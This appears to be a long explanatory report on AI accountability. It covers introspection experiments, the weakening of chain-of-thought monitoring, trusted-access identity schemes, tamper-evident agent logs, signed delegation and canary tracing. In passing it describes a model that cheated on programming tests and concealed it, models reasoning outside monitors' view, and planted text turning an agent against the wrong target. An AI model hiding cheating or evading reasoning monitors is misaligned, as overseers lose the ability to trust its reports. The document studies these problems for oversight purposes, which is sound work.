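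Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this more directly by altering the model's internal state, so that there was a known right answer. For each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded Claude's activations on a request to tell the user about that word, then subtracted the average activations for other words. The difference is a list of numbers, or *vector*, that roughly represents the concept. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into its network. Only after that explanation did Lindsey begin adding the vector to the activations, continuing while the model answered. The prompt ended with the question "Do you detect an injected thought?", which the follow-up study *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also used.

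A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the word, and then named the concept correctly. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The vectors didn't push the model towards saying yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards yes doesn't explain the successes. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added that "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

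Lindsey cautions that the experiment verifies only that the model detected the injection and named it. The model often added vivid descriptions of how the thought felt, and may have made these up.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is more relevant to responsibility. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's answer where it made no sense. When asked about the word, the model described it as an accident. But if Lindsey had also inserted "bread" into the activations just before the word, the model described it as intended. So the model's reports of whether it meant to do something seem to depend on its earlier state. The experiment also shows that an outsider can cause a false claim of intention by altering that state.

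Later studies in 2026 have mostly narrowed the result. The most favourable, *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), found that leading models have privileged access to their own policies (roughly, how they will respond), but the ability did not carry over easily between models or tasks. By contrast, Singh and colleagues cite work by Lederman and Mahowald in which models detected that something was wrong but could not reliably name the concept.

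Singh and colleagues then tested what the models were detecting. In Lindsey's design, "somebody altered my activations" and "something here is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials, so the answers can't show which of the two the model is tracking. They added trials in which the prompt, rather than a change to the activations, pushed the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models frequently reported these as injections, even when explicitly instructed to tell the two apart. The researchers could not test Lindsey's model, which is not accessible outside Anthropic, so stronger models might still do better.

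Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave a model an easier question. They showed the open model OLMo 3 32B nine short sentences, altered its activations on one of them, and asked it which one. At the best setting the model chose correctly 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing, but a simple probe scored 99.1% on the same trials. Early in the model's training, the probe already scored 98.3% while the model's own answers were no better than guesses. A probe could locate the altered sentence above chance even in untrained networks with random weights. The alteration leaves a trace that is easy to find, so reporting it requires little self-inspection. The result was also fragile, since altering a different layer cut the model's score to 37.7%.

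The most discouraging result for relying on self-reports comes from *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), which planted in a model a state associated with pain that changed its behaviour. Researchers could still read the state from the activations at the point where the model formed its answer, and could train the model to name it without error. But when they simply asked, the model reported the state no more often than in matched controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. If this also holds for states that arise naturally, an agent's honest account can leave out something that drives its behaviour.

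### Written reasoning and how long it will last

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, give a reason to trust the chain of thought more than an explanation given afterwards. Nearly all leading models are transformers, in which information passes up through a fixed number of layers for each word or piece of a word. A transformer can feed a result from its late layers back to the early ones only by writing it down and reading it again, so a long enough piece of reasoning has to pass through the text. On easier tasks the model doesn't need to write its reasoning down, but it often does anyway.

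They called this opportunity fragile. Training that rewards only correct final answers could let the reasoning drift from readable English. Training the reasoning to look good could teach a model to leave out the incriminating parts, and even pressure on the final answers might have some of this effect. New designs might also allow long reasoning without text. They advised developers to measure how well monitors can follow the reasoning, publish the results in each model's safety documents, and consider them before training or releasing the model. If the measure fell during training, for instance, a developer might return to an earlier version.

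At first the evidence was fairly encouraging. In March 2026, OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. A model that can't control what it writes in its reasoning will have trouble hiding a plan there.

By September, safety researchers were arguing that OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, pointed out that the company's chief scientist had co-written the 2025 paper asking developers to report such changes. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale. Better base models and some design changes let a model do more without writing out its reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on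 text from other models can also increase its control over what it writes.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reached a similar conclusion from its own tests of models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing any steps. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

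The argument from necessity still applies to tasks beyond that limit, but the limit has risen a long way. Many harmful actions need far less than 40 minutes' thought, and some, such as exporting the wrong mailboxes, need almost none.

Models' ability to work without written reasoning will probably keep improving as a result of ordinary progress. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected evidence about *perplexity*, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. Lowering perplexity is one of developers' main aims in building a base model, and when they do, the finished model consistently becomes better at working without written reasoning. A laboratory could follow all the advice about not training on the reasoning and still lose much of its view of what the model is doing.

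Some of the loss may be repairable. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained models so that their reasoning would carry more information about what they then did. For each prompt, they sample several pairs of reasoning and output, and reward each pair by

$$r = \frac{1}{L}\,\log\frac{p}{m}$$

Here *p* is the probability the model gives to an output after the reasoning that led to it, and *m* is the average probability it gives to the same output across all the sampled pieces of reasoning. Dividing by the output's length *L* keeps long outputs from dominating. If *p* and *m* are equal, the reasoning gave no specific information about the output, and the reward is zero. A penalty for changing which outputs follow a given piece of reasoning discourages the model from inventing a private code.

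They tried this on a small model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and conceal it. After the repair, a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught 37.4% of the cheating, up from 1.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. They also repaired a larger model whose reasoning had become less informative through training to keep it short. On one set of science questions, they recovered 56.3% of the loss and kept about four-fifths of the reduction in length. These are real gains, but the monitor still missed more than 60% of the cheating, and both models are far weaker than Astra.

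Confessions might be less affected by the loss of readable reasoning, since OpenAI found that they work even when the model writes no chain of thought. That makes the reliability of confessions more important.

### What the sceptics' objection covers

Sceptics point out that a self-report is just more generated text. Models have learned from human writing about motives and feelings, so they can supply a plausible reason whether or not it is the true one. Singh and colleagues cite the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued in 1977 that people, too, often invent explanations for their own behaviour. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right, but none volunteered position as the reason. People can sincerely give a wrong explanation in this way, and experiments on models have also found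 explanations that leave out something that influenced the output.

This is a strong objection to relying on a model's account of its reasons. If the agent reports that it exported every mailbox because the list of names was missing, the investigators have a hypothesis that they need to test by rerunning the task with the list restored. The objection is even stronger against reports of internal states, because the models reported so little of the planted pain state. It is weaker against a chain of thought on a very hard task, where the model needs the text to reach its answer. But Korbak and colleagues concede that even then the text may contain only the innocent part of the reasoning.

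Doubts about a model's ability to introspect do very little to weaken its reports about actions, which somebody can check against the files. It makes no difference whether the agent got the number of exports from self-inspection, the transcript or a lucky guess. The same goes for an explanation of what a script does, and for an admission that the agent broke a particular rule. These reports cover most of what the company needs to know in the morning, and a model can provide them without being able to introspect.

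Better introspection wouldn't help a model identify the user's purpose, because the model has only the user's word for it. Suppose there is no lawsuit, and the person who asked for the twenty mailboxes is a thief with a stolen password. The agent exports exactly those twenty, and its confession correctly lists every instruction as met. Its chain of thought might include a suspicion, which a monitor could pass on, but the agent would be guessing from the same request that a classifier reads. Somebody has to check with the company to find out whether the lawsuit exists, and to do that they need to know whose account made the request.

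## The view that providers must know who the user is

On this view, the provider should decide dual-use requests, such as the one for twenty mailboxes, using facts about the user that are hard to fake instead of what the user types. These facts include a checked identity document, a job at a known hospital or a licence to work with dangerous viruses.

Such facts could solve a problem that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had in 2025. The ordinary commercial version of Claude was refusing some of the agency's prompts. When Anthropic learned of this, it worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's mission, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a later dispute between Anthropic and the government. The prompts presumably stayed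 the same, but Anthropic now knew that they came from disease specialists.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes a general scheme for taking account of who the user is. The paper's example is a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs to know this, and so does someone who wants to alter a virus to escape immunity. A provider that sees only the question has to refuse both or answer both.

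### Matching answers to credentials

Under Wybitul's scheme, the provider first works with experts to sort sensitive knowledge into categories by subject and risk. Biologists already grade microbes by how dangerous they are to handle, but a category such as "work with this virus" is too broad. The experts would split it into obtaining the virus, growing it, purifying it and running the special equipment, and estimate how often each part serves harmless and harmful ends. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers some evidence that people can do this, since its schedules list the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons themselves.

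Next, the provider decides what a user must prove to get answers in each category. In Wybitul's illustration, basic biology is open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. An identity check costs less than two dollars per user, and Wybitul expects the check mainly to deter misuse and leave a trail for investigators. The certificate is meant to show that the holder can handle sensitive material responsibly.

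The system then has to recognise which category an answer belongs to while the model is writing it. A provider could train a separate model for each level of permission, but might need dozens of them. It could use classifiers, which already exist, though attackers can sometimes exploit a classifier that is less capable than the model it checks. Wybitul also suggests storing each kind of sensitive knowledge in its own small module inside the model. When the virology module switches on, a program outside the model checks whether the user has permission for virology. In principle, an attacker who kept the module off to avoid the check would also lose access to the knowledge, but nobody has yet shown that this works.

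Finally, the system refuses a user who lacks the right credential and tells them which check they would need to pass. If the classifier's result is uncertain, the provider might let the model write the answer, but log the exchange in more detail and review the answer before releasing it.

If a provider asks for credentials only where it would otherwise refuse, it helps some honest users and leaves none worse off. Asking for them on questions that models now answer freely does inconvenience honest users. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. That figure is a little misleading, because nearly all of the inconvenience would fall on biologists.

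The paper also acknowledges that classifiers will miscategorize some answers, and that some dangerous knowledge may consist entirely of pieces that harmless work needs, in which case no category separates the dangerous knowledge from the harmless work.

A credential still doesn't reveal what the holder wants an answer for. It changes the odds. Suppose a fraction *q* of the people asking a question are malicious, and that a share *h* of the honest people and a share *m* of the malicious ones pass the check. Among those who pass, the odds that a given person is malicious are

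$$\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{m}{h}$$

With made-up numbers, if one person in 10,000 is malicious, and 80% of honest people and 2% of malicious people pass the check, then about one in 400,000 of those who pass is malicious. By the comparison of benefit and damage described earlier, an answer is then worth giving even if a malicious user could do 400,000 times as much damage as an honest user gains, up from 10,000 times without the check. The check makes many more answers reasonable to give, but a fifth of honest people fail it. For help with a weapon that could kill thousands, one in 400,000 may still be too many, so it makes sense to withhold some answers even from vetted users.

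Checking who the user is also does little when the institution is the problem. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research, so they could have proved their qualifications and sincerely given a false account of the work's purpose.

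### The programmes of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic now run versions of this idea under the name *trusted access*. OpenAI opened its programme for security work in February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in some code and may intend either to fix them or to exploit them.

The programme began with automated identity checks. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, individuals can verify themselves and companies can request access for a team. Members who want more permissive tools must provide further evidence that they are legitimate defenders. In April, Tarre's *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* (2026) reported that OpenAI was expanding the programme from a limited group to thousands of individuals and hundreds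 of teams. Those in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions that was trained for defensive work.

OpenAI still prohibits members from taking data out of systems without permission, making or deploying malware, and carrying out destructive or unauthorised tests. It also uses automated monitors to look for signs of suspicious activity.

OpenAI's biology programme is open to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company, according to its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. OpenAI checks an applicant's biosafety and security controls and its intended use before letting its models give more detailed answers on dual-use subjects. These checks are useful because a laboratory's locks and safety procedures exist before anyone types a request, and an inspector can visit them. In May 2026, OpenAI also extended access to its GPT-Rosalind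 model to vetted developers and US government partners working on biodefence and pandemic preparedness, according to *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

Anthropic sells the same model in two forms. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) says that anyone can use Fable 5.1, while Mythos 5.1, whose safeguards allow more work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, is available only through trusted access. Anthropic split the model this way because it judged, in its *System Card* (2026) for the two models, that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon.

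The boundary between the two forms is not fixed. Fable 5.1 will search source code for vulnerabilities for any user, although the US government restricted Fable 5 in June because of that ability. Anthropic also uses Mythos 5.1's capabilities in Claude Security, a product open to all its enterprise customers. Offering such a product seems a sensible compromise, since a finished product can give customers some of the benefit with less freedom to redirect the model.

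Identity checks are less useful if the provider keeps no record of what the verified person did. In its September threat report, Anthropic concluded that safe access to dual-use biology requires data retention and information about accounts and institutions, though it was by then moving away from its own 30-day retention requirement.

Other industries have checked their customers for much longer. A bank has to establish who is opening an account and, if it is a company, who ultimately owns it, and then watch for suspicious payments and report them. Many companies that make DNA to order screen both the customer and the sequence, and they ask about the laboratory if an order is for part of a dangerous virus. These businesses can trace where their product goes more easily than an AI provider can, because a payment has a recipient and DNA has to be sent to an address, while anyone can copy a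 model's answer and pass it on. But a large bank that handles payments for a smaller one has a problem that AI providers share, because it depends on the smaller bank's checks on customers it never meets.

### Customers behind the customer

The threat report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, shows that the account holder and the user are often different people. One account belonged to a reseller who passed on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. They exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Anthropic would have learned nothing about these customers by verifying the reseller's passport. Judging the account by its history would also have worked poorly, because the history mixed all of the customers' purposes together.

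In May 2026, Anthropic investigated a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer its service. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks behind them, and told the authorities and other AI laboratories. The operator returned within days, and within weeks it was developing the platform from new accounts under new identities.

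Stolen credentials cause a worse kind of error, because the verified name in the provider's records belongs to an innocent company. A company's software identifies itself to the provider with an *API key*, a string of characters that works much like a password. One political hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. A check at sign-up establishes who opened an account, but the provider needs another way to tell who is using it a month later.

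Anthropic says some of the hidden users are large companies. It accuses the Chinese company Alibaba of running a campaign to train its own models on Claude's answers. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts used in the campaign, the traffic moved to a second group of accounts. Anthropic also accuses Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, of secretly forwarding its customers' requests to Claude and showing them the replies as Kimi's, almost 300,000 times in one ten-day period. If so, those customers were using Claude without knowing it.

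Resale also affects OpenAI. According to the threat report, another Chinese AI company, MiniMax, used a shell company to set up a service that resells only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic suspects that MiniMax did this to collect users' exchanges with those models and train its own models on them.

In the made-up example above, the check worked because only 2% of malicious users passed. If resale and theft let half of them through, about one in 16,000 users of verified accounts would be malicious. That is not much better than the one in 10,000 with no check, and a fifth of honest users would still be shut out.

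These cases are stronger evidence against ordinary accounts than against trusted access. Anthropic asks for proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and bans accounts that fail to provide it. Many of the people in the report may therefore not have faced a check until they attracted attention. The company had seen no attempts to copy Mythos 5, which only vetted customers could use. One criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all failed.

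That is encouraging, though Anthropic can only report the attempts it noticed. It also found groups trying to reach restricted models through the companies that test them and through trusted access programmes. As these programmes grow from a few partners to thousands of people, thieves will have more accounts to target, each worth more than an ordinary one.

### Privacy, exclusion and gatekeeping

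An identity scheme links real names to what people ask, and people ask models about their illnesses, legal troubles and unpublished research. Wybitul accepts that this creates risks of surveillance and leaks, and recommends clear privacy policies and tools such as Clio, Anthropic's system for studying how people use Claude while protecting their privacy. Such tools can help with routine monitoring, but Wybitul also wants a trail that investigators can follow after an incident, and that works only if somebody can connect a name to a request. A provider could reduce the danger by having a separate verification company hold the names and release one only on a legal order. That company would then need very good security.

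Independent researchers complain instead that some programmes exclude them. A freelance security tester can apply to OpenAI's cybersecurity programme as an individual, but its biology programme is for institutions. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards create high friction for some researchers with beneficial aims. Certificates that are routine in one country may not exist in another. Wybitul suggests that providers work with regional authorities and approve people by hand in the meantime. This would help, but someone at the provider would have to judge a laboratory in a country they may know little about.

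In June 2026, Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline to comply with a US government order that barred foreign nationals from using them, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). DIGIT later reported that the government had lifted the controls and that Anthropic was preparing to restore access to Fable 5 worldwide. Officials can verify a user's nationality, but it is a poor guide to purpose, and the order treated a British hospital's security team the same way as a hostile spy.

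Anthropic's regional bans have a similar weakness. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A ban gives these scientists a reason to use a reseller, and the provider can then no longer tell them apart from the customers it is worried about. Anthropic could reply that some of the projects had notable dual-use potential and that it can't inspect the laboratories. That is a fair reason to withhold the most dangerous help, but a weaker reason to refuse all other help.

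The gatekeeping objection is that a few companies decide who counts as a legitimate defender or scientist. OpenAI answers that objective identity checks avoid arbitrary decisions and let it admit many more people, as summarised in *OpenAI Scales Verified Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber for Defenders*. This works well for the lower tiers, where a person either has a valid document or doesn't. At the top, someone still has to judge whether an applicant's work is defensive enough, and in February OpenAI offered its most permissive access by invitation only.

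Governments can also decide who gets access. In June 2026, at the Trump administration's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers the administration had approved. O'Brien reported that OpenAI called this temporary and did not want it to become the long-term default. Officials may know things about a customer that a company doesn't, but they can also use approval to reward friends and punish critics.

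The best reply to all these objections is Wybitul's point that verification adds an option and takes nothing away, but it holds only if the provider would otherwise have refused the request. Once a provider has built a verification system, it can easily start asking for credentials on questions it used to answer for everyone, and users who can't provide them lose access to those answers.

### A known customer whose use is invisible

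A provider that knows exactly who its customer is may still not know what the customer does with the model. Anthropic was in this position with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Since March 2025, the department had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic knew who the customer was, and the department had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret clearance.

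Anthropic's terms for the department always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described these limits as "purely contractual", because Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them and can't directly see how the department uses the model. Claude Gov records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts. Anthropic also can't change the model or shut it down after delivery.

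In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in the second. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth answered that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department, and set a deadline of 27 February 2026. Anthropic refused. That day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems.

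On 27 August, the court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it due process, and had no adequate basis for the designation. The government's original case relied on the idea that Anthropic could secretly interfere with Claude during military operations. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it had no access to the deployed models. This lack of access helped Anthropic in court, though it had also left the company unable to check whether its own limits were being followed.

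The ruling didn't settle whether a supplier should be able to restrict how an army uses its product. The department remained free to choose another supplier. MeriTalk reported that the department had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic by June, and that a federal appeals court in Washington had declined to halt the department's restrictions in a separate case.

A reasonable argument for the department's position is that elected governments and their officers answer for military decisions, and that a private company could cause a dangerous delay if it had to approve particular operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the risk assessment, said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time to request exceptions to its limits. Anthropic would have learned from these calls only about the sensitive uses that officials chose to mention.

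A contractual limit still helps, because an official who receives an improper order can point to it, and the supplier has grounds to end the contract if a breach comes to light. But the supplier has to learn of the breach from someone, and asking questions can be held against it. Michael's assessment listed among the reasons for concern that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of its technology during active operations. He later explained that this referred to a comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already told the department that the company had no objection to that use. Anthropic could not have checked for itself whether the department was keeping to the two limits without records that only the department and its contractors held.

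## The view that every action must be traceable to an account

Anthropic had no record of its customer's conduct and so could not check it. Supporters of traceability would start by creating such records. They accept that a provider often can't know what an output is for when the model produces it, and that some dishonest users will pass any identity check. So they want to settle responsibility afterwards, using records good enough for others to reconstruct what an agent did and identify who started it.

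By then there is usually more evidence. On the night of the mailbox export, a thief's request can look exactly like a lawyer's. A week later, the mail may be for sale, or someone may have found that the lawsuit never existed. Meanwhile, honest users can keep working because nobody refuses their requests on suspicion.

Records also help with unintended harm. Chocron and colleagues describe a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that sends another company millions of queries an hour. Its owner has a legitimate purpose and would pass an identity check, and each query is harmless by itself. The company receiving the queries needs to reach someone who can switch the agent off.

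Tracing every action to an account works best for harm that people can stop or compensate for. It offers much less protection against a weapon that could kill thousands, because even a perfect record would come too late.

### What the log has to hold

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Agents* that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable. They call a system *accountable* if an auditor can determine whether it complied with policy and, if it didn't, who was responsible. It is *auditable* if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to do this. *Auditing* is reconstructing events from that evidence. This definition of accountability is less demanding than Bovens's because it requires neither a forum nor consequences, so a system could be accountable even if nothing happened to whoever was at fault.

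For the overnight mailbox job, one entry in a good log might look like this (the details are made up):

```
time        2026-11-12 02:14:07
acting      agent B, for agent A, for user j.ortiz
request     export the twenty mailboxes on the legal list
tool        New-MailboxExportRequest
parameters  mailbox m.chen, file \\SERVER01\PSTFileShare\m.chen.pst
result      export queued
approval    ticket 4471, r.patel, 17:32 the previous day
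reasoning   stored separately, fingerprint 9c1e...
previous    fingerprint of the entry before this one, 71ab...
```

Without the action's parameters, an auditor would know that the agent exported a mailbox but not whose mailbox it was. Nian and colleagues therefore measure separately whether an action appears in the log and how many of the fields needed to reconstruct it remain.

Omitting a single field from the log can make a rule impossible to check. Suppose the company forbids exports without prior approval. An auditor checking the log may find that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that there isn't enough information to decide. If the log has no approval field, the auditor can't decide for any export, no matter how many entries there are.

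The log also needs to include failed attempts. Perhaps the agent first tried to export all 400 mailboxes, was blocked, and tried again with twenty. A log of only successful actions would omit the blocked attempt and make the run look problem-free.

On long tasks, summaries that replace older material can create another gap. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends recording which constraints each summary kept or dropped and including a pointer to the full transcript. If a summary dropped the instruction to export only twenty mailboxes, an investigator could then see which one did.

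The model's reasoning is worth keeping as a lead, but it is a self-report, and the model shouldn't write the rest of the log either. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) instead has the software that runs the tools issue a signed receipt after each call, with the tool's name, the time, the number of results, and fingerprints of the input and output. If the model reports five results and the receipt records three, the mismatch is obvious. Comparing the receipts with the model's account also shows which calls it claimed but never made, and which it left out.

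Even a complete log needs interpretation. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, gave automated systems the history of an agent's run and a question about one of its actions. If the agent cancelled a flight, asking which policy justified the cancellation and asking where the agent got the reservation number would have different answers. The researchers' system found the right source 64.5% of the time, against 60.4% for the best frontier model they tried. Even their system failed in more than a third of cases, so a person still has to check an automated auditor's findings before anyone is blamed.

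### Making tampering evident

A log is poor evidence if the person it incriminates can edit it. The usual protection is a *hash chain*. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different one. If $e_i$ is the content of entry *i* and *H* is the hash function, the fingerprint stored with that entry is

$$h_i = H(e_i, h_{i-1})$$

Each entry's fingerprint depends on the fingerprint of the entry before it. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, built a simple version of this chain, with a program that recomputes it and reports the first mismatch. If someone changes the approver's name in entry 57, that entry no longer matches its fingerprint. Correcting the fingerprint only moves the mismatch to entry 58.

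An insider who controls the whole file can still alter an entry and recompute every later fingerprint, or delete the last few entries. The company can guard against this by regularly sending the latest fingerprint to an outside auditor, who would notice if the chain no longer included it.

Nian and colleagues grade the protection of logs from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone with access can change the log unnoticed. Level 1 prevents deletion and reordering, level 2 adds a hash chain, and level 3 adds digital signatures, which outsiders can check without relying on the original system. Signing an old log helps less because someone may already have altered it. No level of protection can reveal an action that the system never recorded.

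None of this takes much time or storage. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a median delay of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes of storage per event for hash-chained logs. The almost 1,900 actions in Anthropic's security test would therefore take up less than a megabyte, not counting the content stored elsewhere. Nian and colleagues report a longer delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a tool called Aegis, which also checks each action against the company's rules before allowing it. That delay is still negligible compared with the seconds a model takes to respond.

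But few systems seem to have such protection so far. Only two of the earlier approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed had any form of tamper-evident record. They also cite a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects that produced 617 security findings, 44% of them critical. The scan looked for insecure code, such as tools that accept unchecked input from the model, so it is only indirect evidence about the logs. Members of the same team built both the scanner and Aegis, and they haven't yet carried out a complete audit of a real system.

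### Following the chain back to a person

Aegis reliably records which agent carried out an action, but only part of the chain of delegation behind it. Nian and colleagues propose a measure for this called *attribution completeness*:

$$AC = \frac{\text{relevant actions whose full chain the log recovers}}{\text{all relevant actions}}$$

Suppose a user instructs agent A, which delegates the work to agent B, and B calls an outside service ten times. The full chain for each call runs from B through A to the user. If the log is enough to recover that chain for seven calls but shows only B for the other three, attribution completeness is 7/10.

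A second measure, average depth, is the mean number of links the log recovers per call before one is missing. Here it is (7 × 3 + 3 × 1)/10 = 2.4 out of a possible 3. If the log had also recovered A for the three incomplete calls, the average depth would rise to 2.7. Completeness would still be 0.7, because those calls wouldn't lead to a person.

Even with a score of 0.7, the three incomplete calls could be the ones that sent mail out of the company. Calculating the score also requires knowing the true chains, so a company can do it in a test but not during a real investigation.

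Actions often become untraceable when one agent hands work to another. According to *AIP* (2026), neither of the two dominant agent protocols establishes who the agents are. These protocols are Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), for using tools, and Google's Agent-to-Agent (A2A), for passing work between agents. Under A2A, an agent declares its own identity. When agent A delegates a task to agent B, nothing verifies A's authority, limits what B may do or records the handover.

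*Signed delegation* is meant to fill this gap. In the version described in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), the human owner signs a credential that names the agent, its permissions and how long they last, and the owner can revoke it early. For the mailbox job, the user could sign a credential allowing agent A to export twenty named mailboxes before six in the morning. If A gives half the work to B, it adds a signed credential for only those ten mailboxes. The mail server checks both signatures before it starts an export, then stores them with the log entry. With this check in place, the service would have refused B's three untraceable calls.

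*How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that when actions are signed, investigators can follow the signing key back through the delegations to a human principal without deciding whether today's agent is the one that acted yesterday. A court might struggle to decide that, because agents can be copied, restarted and given new models.

The need to trace actions to an account is growing. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, report that machine identities, which include agents, service accounts and access tokens, outnumber human ones in companies by more than 80 to 1. Payment systems seem to have made the most progress. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a Google protocol in which the user's authorisation is a signed mandate tied to the contents of the transaction, and a Visa protocol that authenticates agents to merchants.

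There is no settled general standard. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) compares three of the many proposals. Two were developed independently and are both called AAuth. The third, AIMS, is under discussion at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. In October, NIST, the US standards agency, was still setting out general principles in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). In August, the intelligence official Doug Cossa said that the US government had no unified system for identifying AI agents across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

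Existing permissions are also coarse. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that MCP and A2A standardise only broad scopes, which in the mailbox case might mean permission to export any mailbox instead of twenty particular ones. Even a narrow permission doesn't prevent the *confused deputy* problem. As *AI Identity* (2026) explains, an attacker can plant text that leads a correctly authenticated agent to use its privileges against the wrong target. Every signature would be valid, and the chain would lead to the company whose agent the attacker tricked. That company can stop the agent, but investigators still have to find the attacker.

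### Finding the account behind an unknown agent

Signed delegation depends on agents carrying credentials, and many carry none. The evidence is then split between the victim, who doesn't know which provider to ask, and the provider, which can't tell which of its many sessions is causing the harm. In the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, nothing in the attack traffic showed that OpenAI was the company to contact.

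Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace an agent to an account. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places distinctive content, which they call a *canary*, where the agent will read it. The canary can be as simple as an unusual reference code in a reply to a customer-service message. To respond, the agent has to pass the text to its model, so the code ends up in the provider's log next to an account.

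The authority notes when the agent read the code, then sends the code and a short time window to each participating provider. The provider searches the sessions active in that window and ranks the matches. The provider can warn or suspend an account itself, or give the results to the authority for an investigation. Ordinary users don't have to register their agents, and the authority never sees unrelated sessions.

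If an agent accepts messages, the authority can write to it. Otherwise, the authority has to predict where the agent will go next. An agent working through a company's file servers will probably reach the next one, so investigators could leave a file with a unique name there and set an alarm to go off when something reads it. If they guess wrong, they miss an opportunity but don't incriminate anybody.

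In the tests of exact codes, the researchers recovered every code they had put into conversations and into the servers used for hacking exercises. On web pages, the most durable codes reached the model more than 60% of the time even when another model had first extracted the page's content.

Speech recognition or summarising can destroy an exact code, so the researchers also tested *semantic canaries*. These are properties of the content, such as a caller's mood or the layout of a page. Many sessions share any one property, so the authority secretly picks a combination, and the provider looks for sessions in which a classifier detects enough of them. With five properties in each combination, the results were:

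| Setting | Properties needed for a match | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
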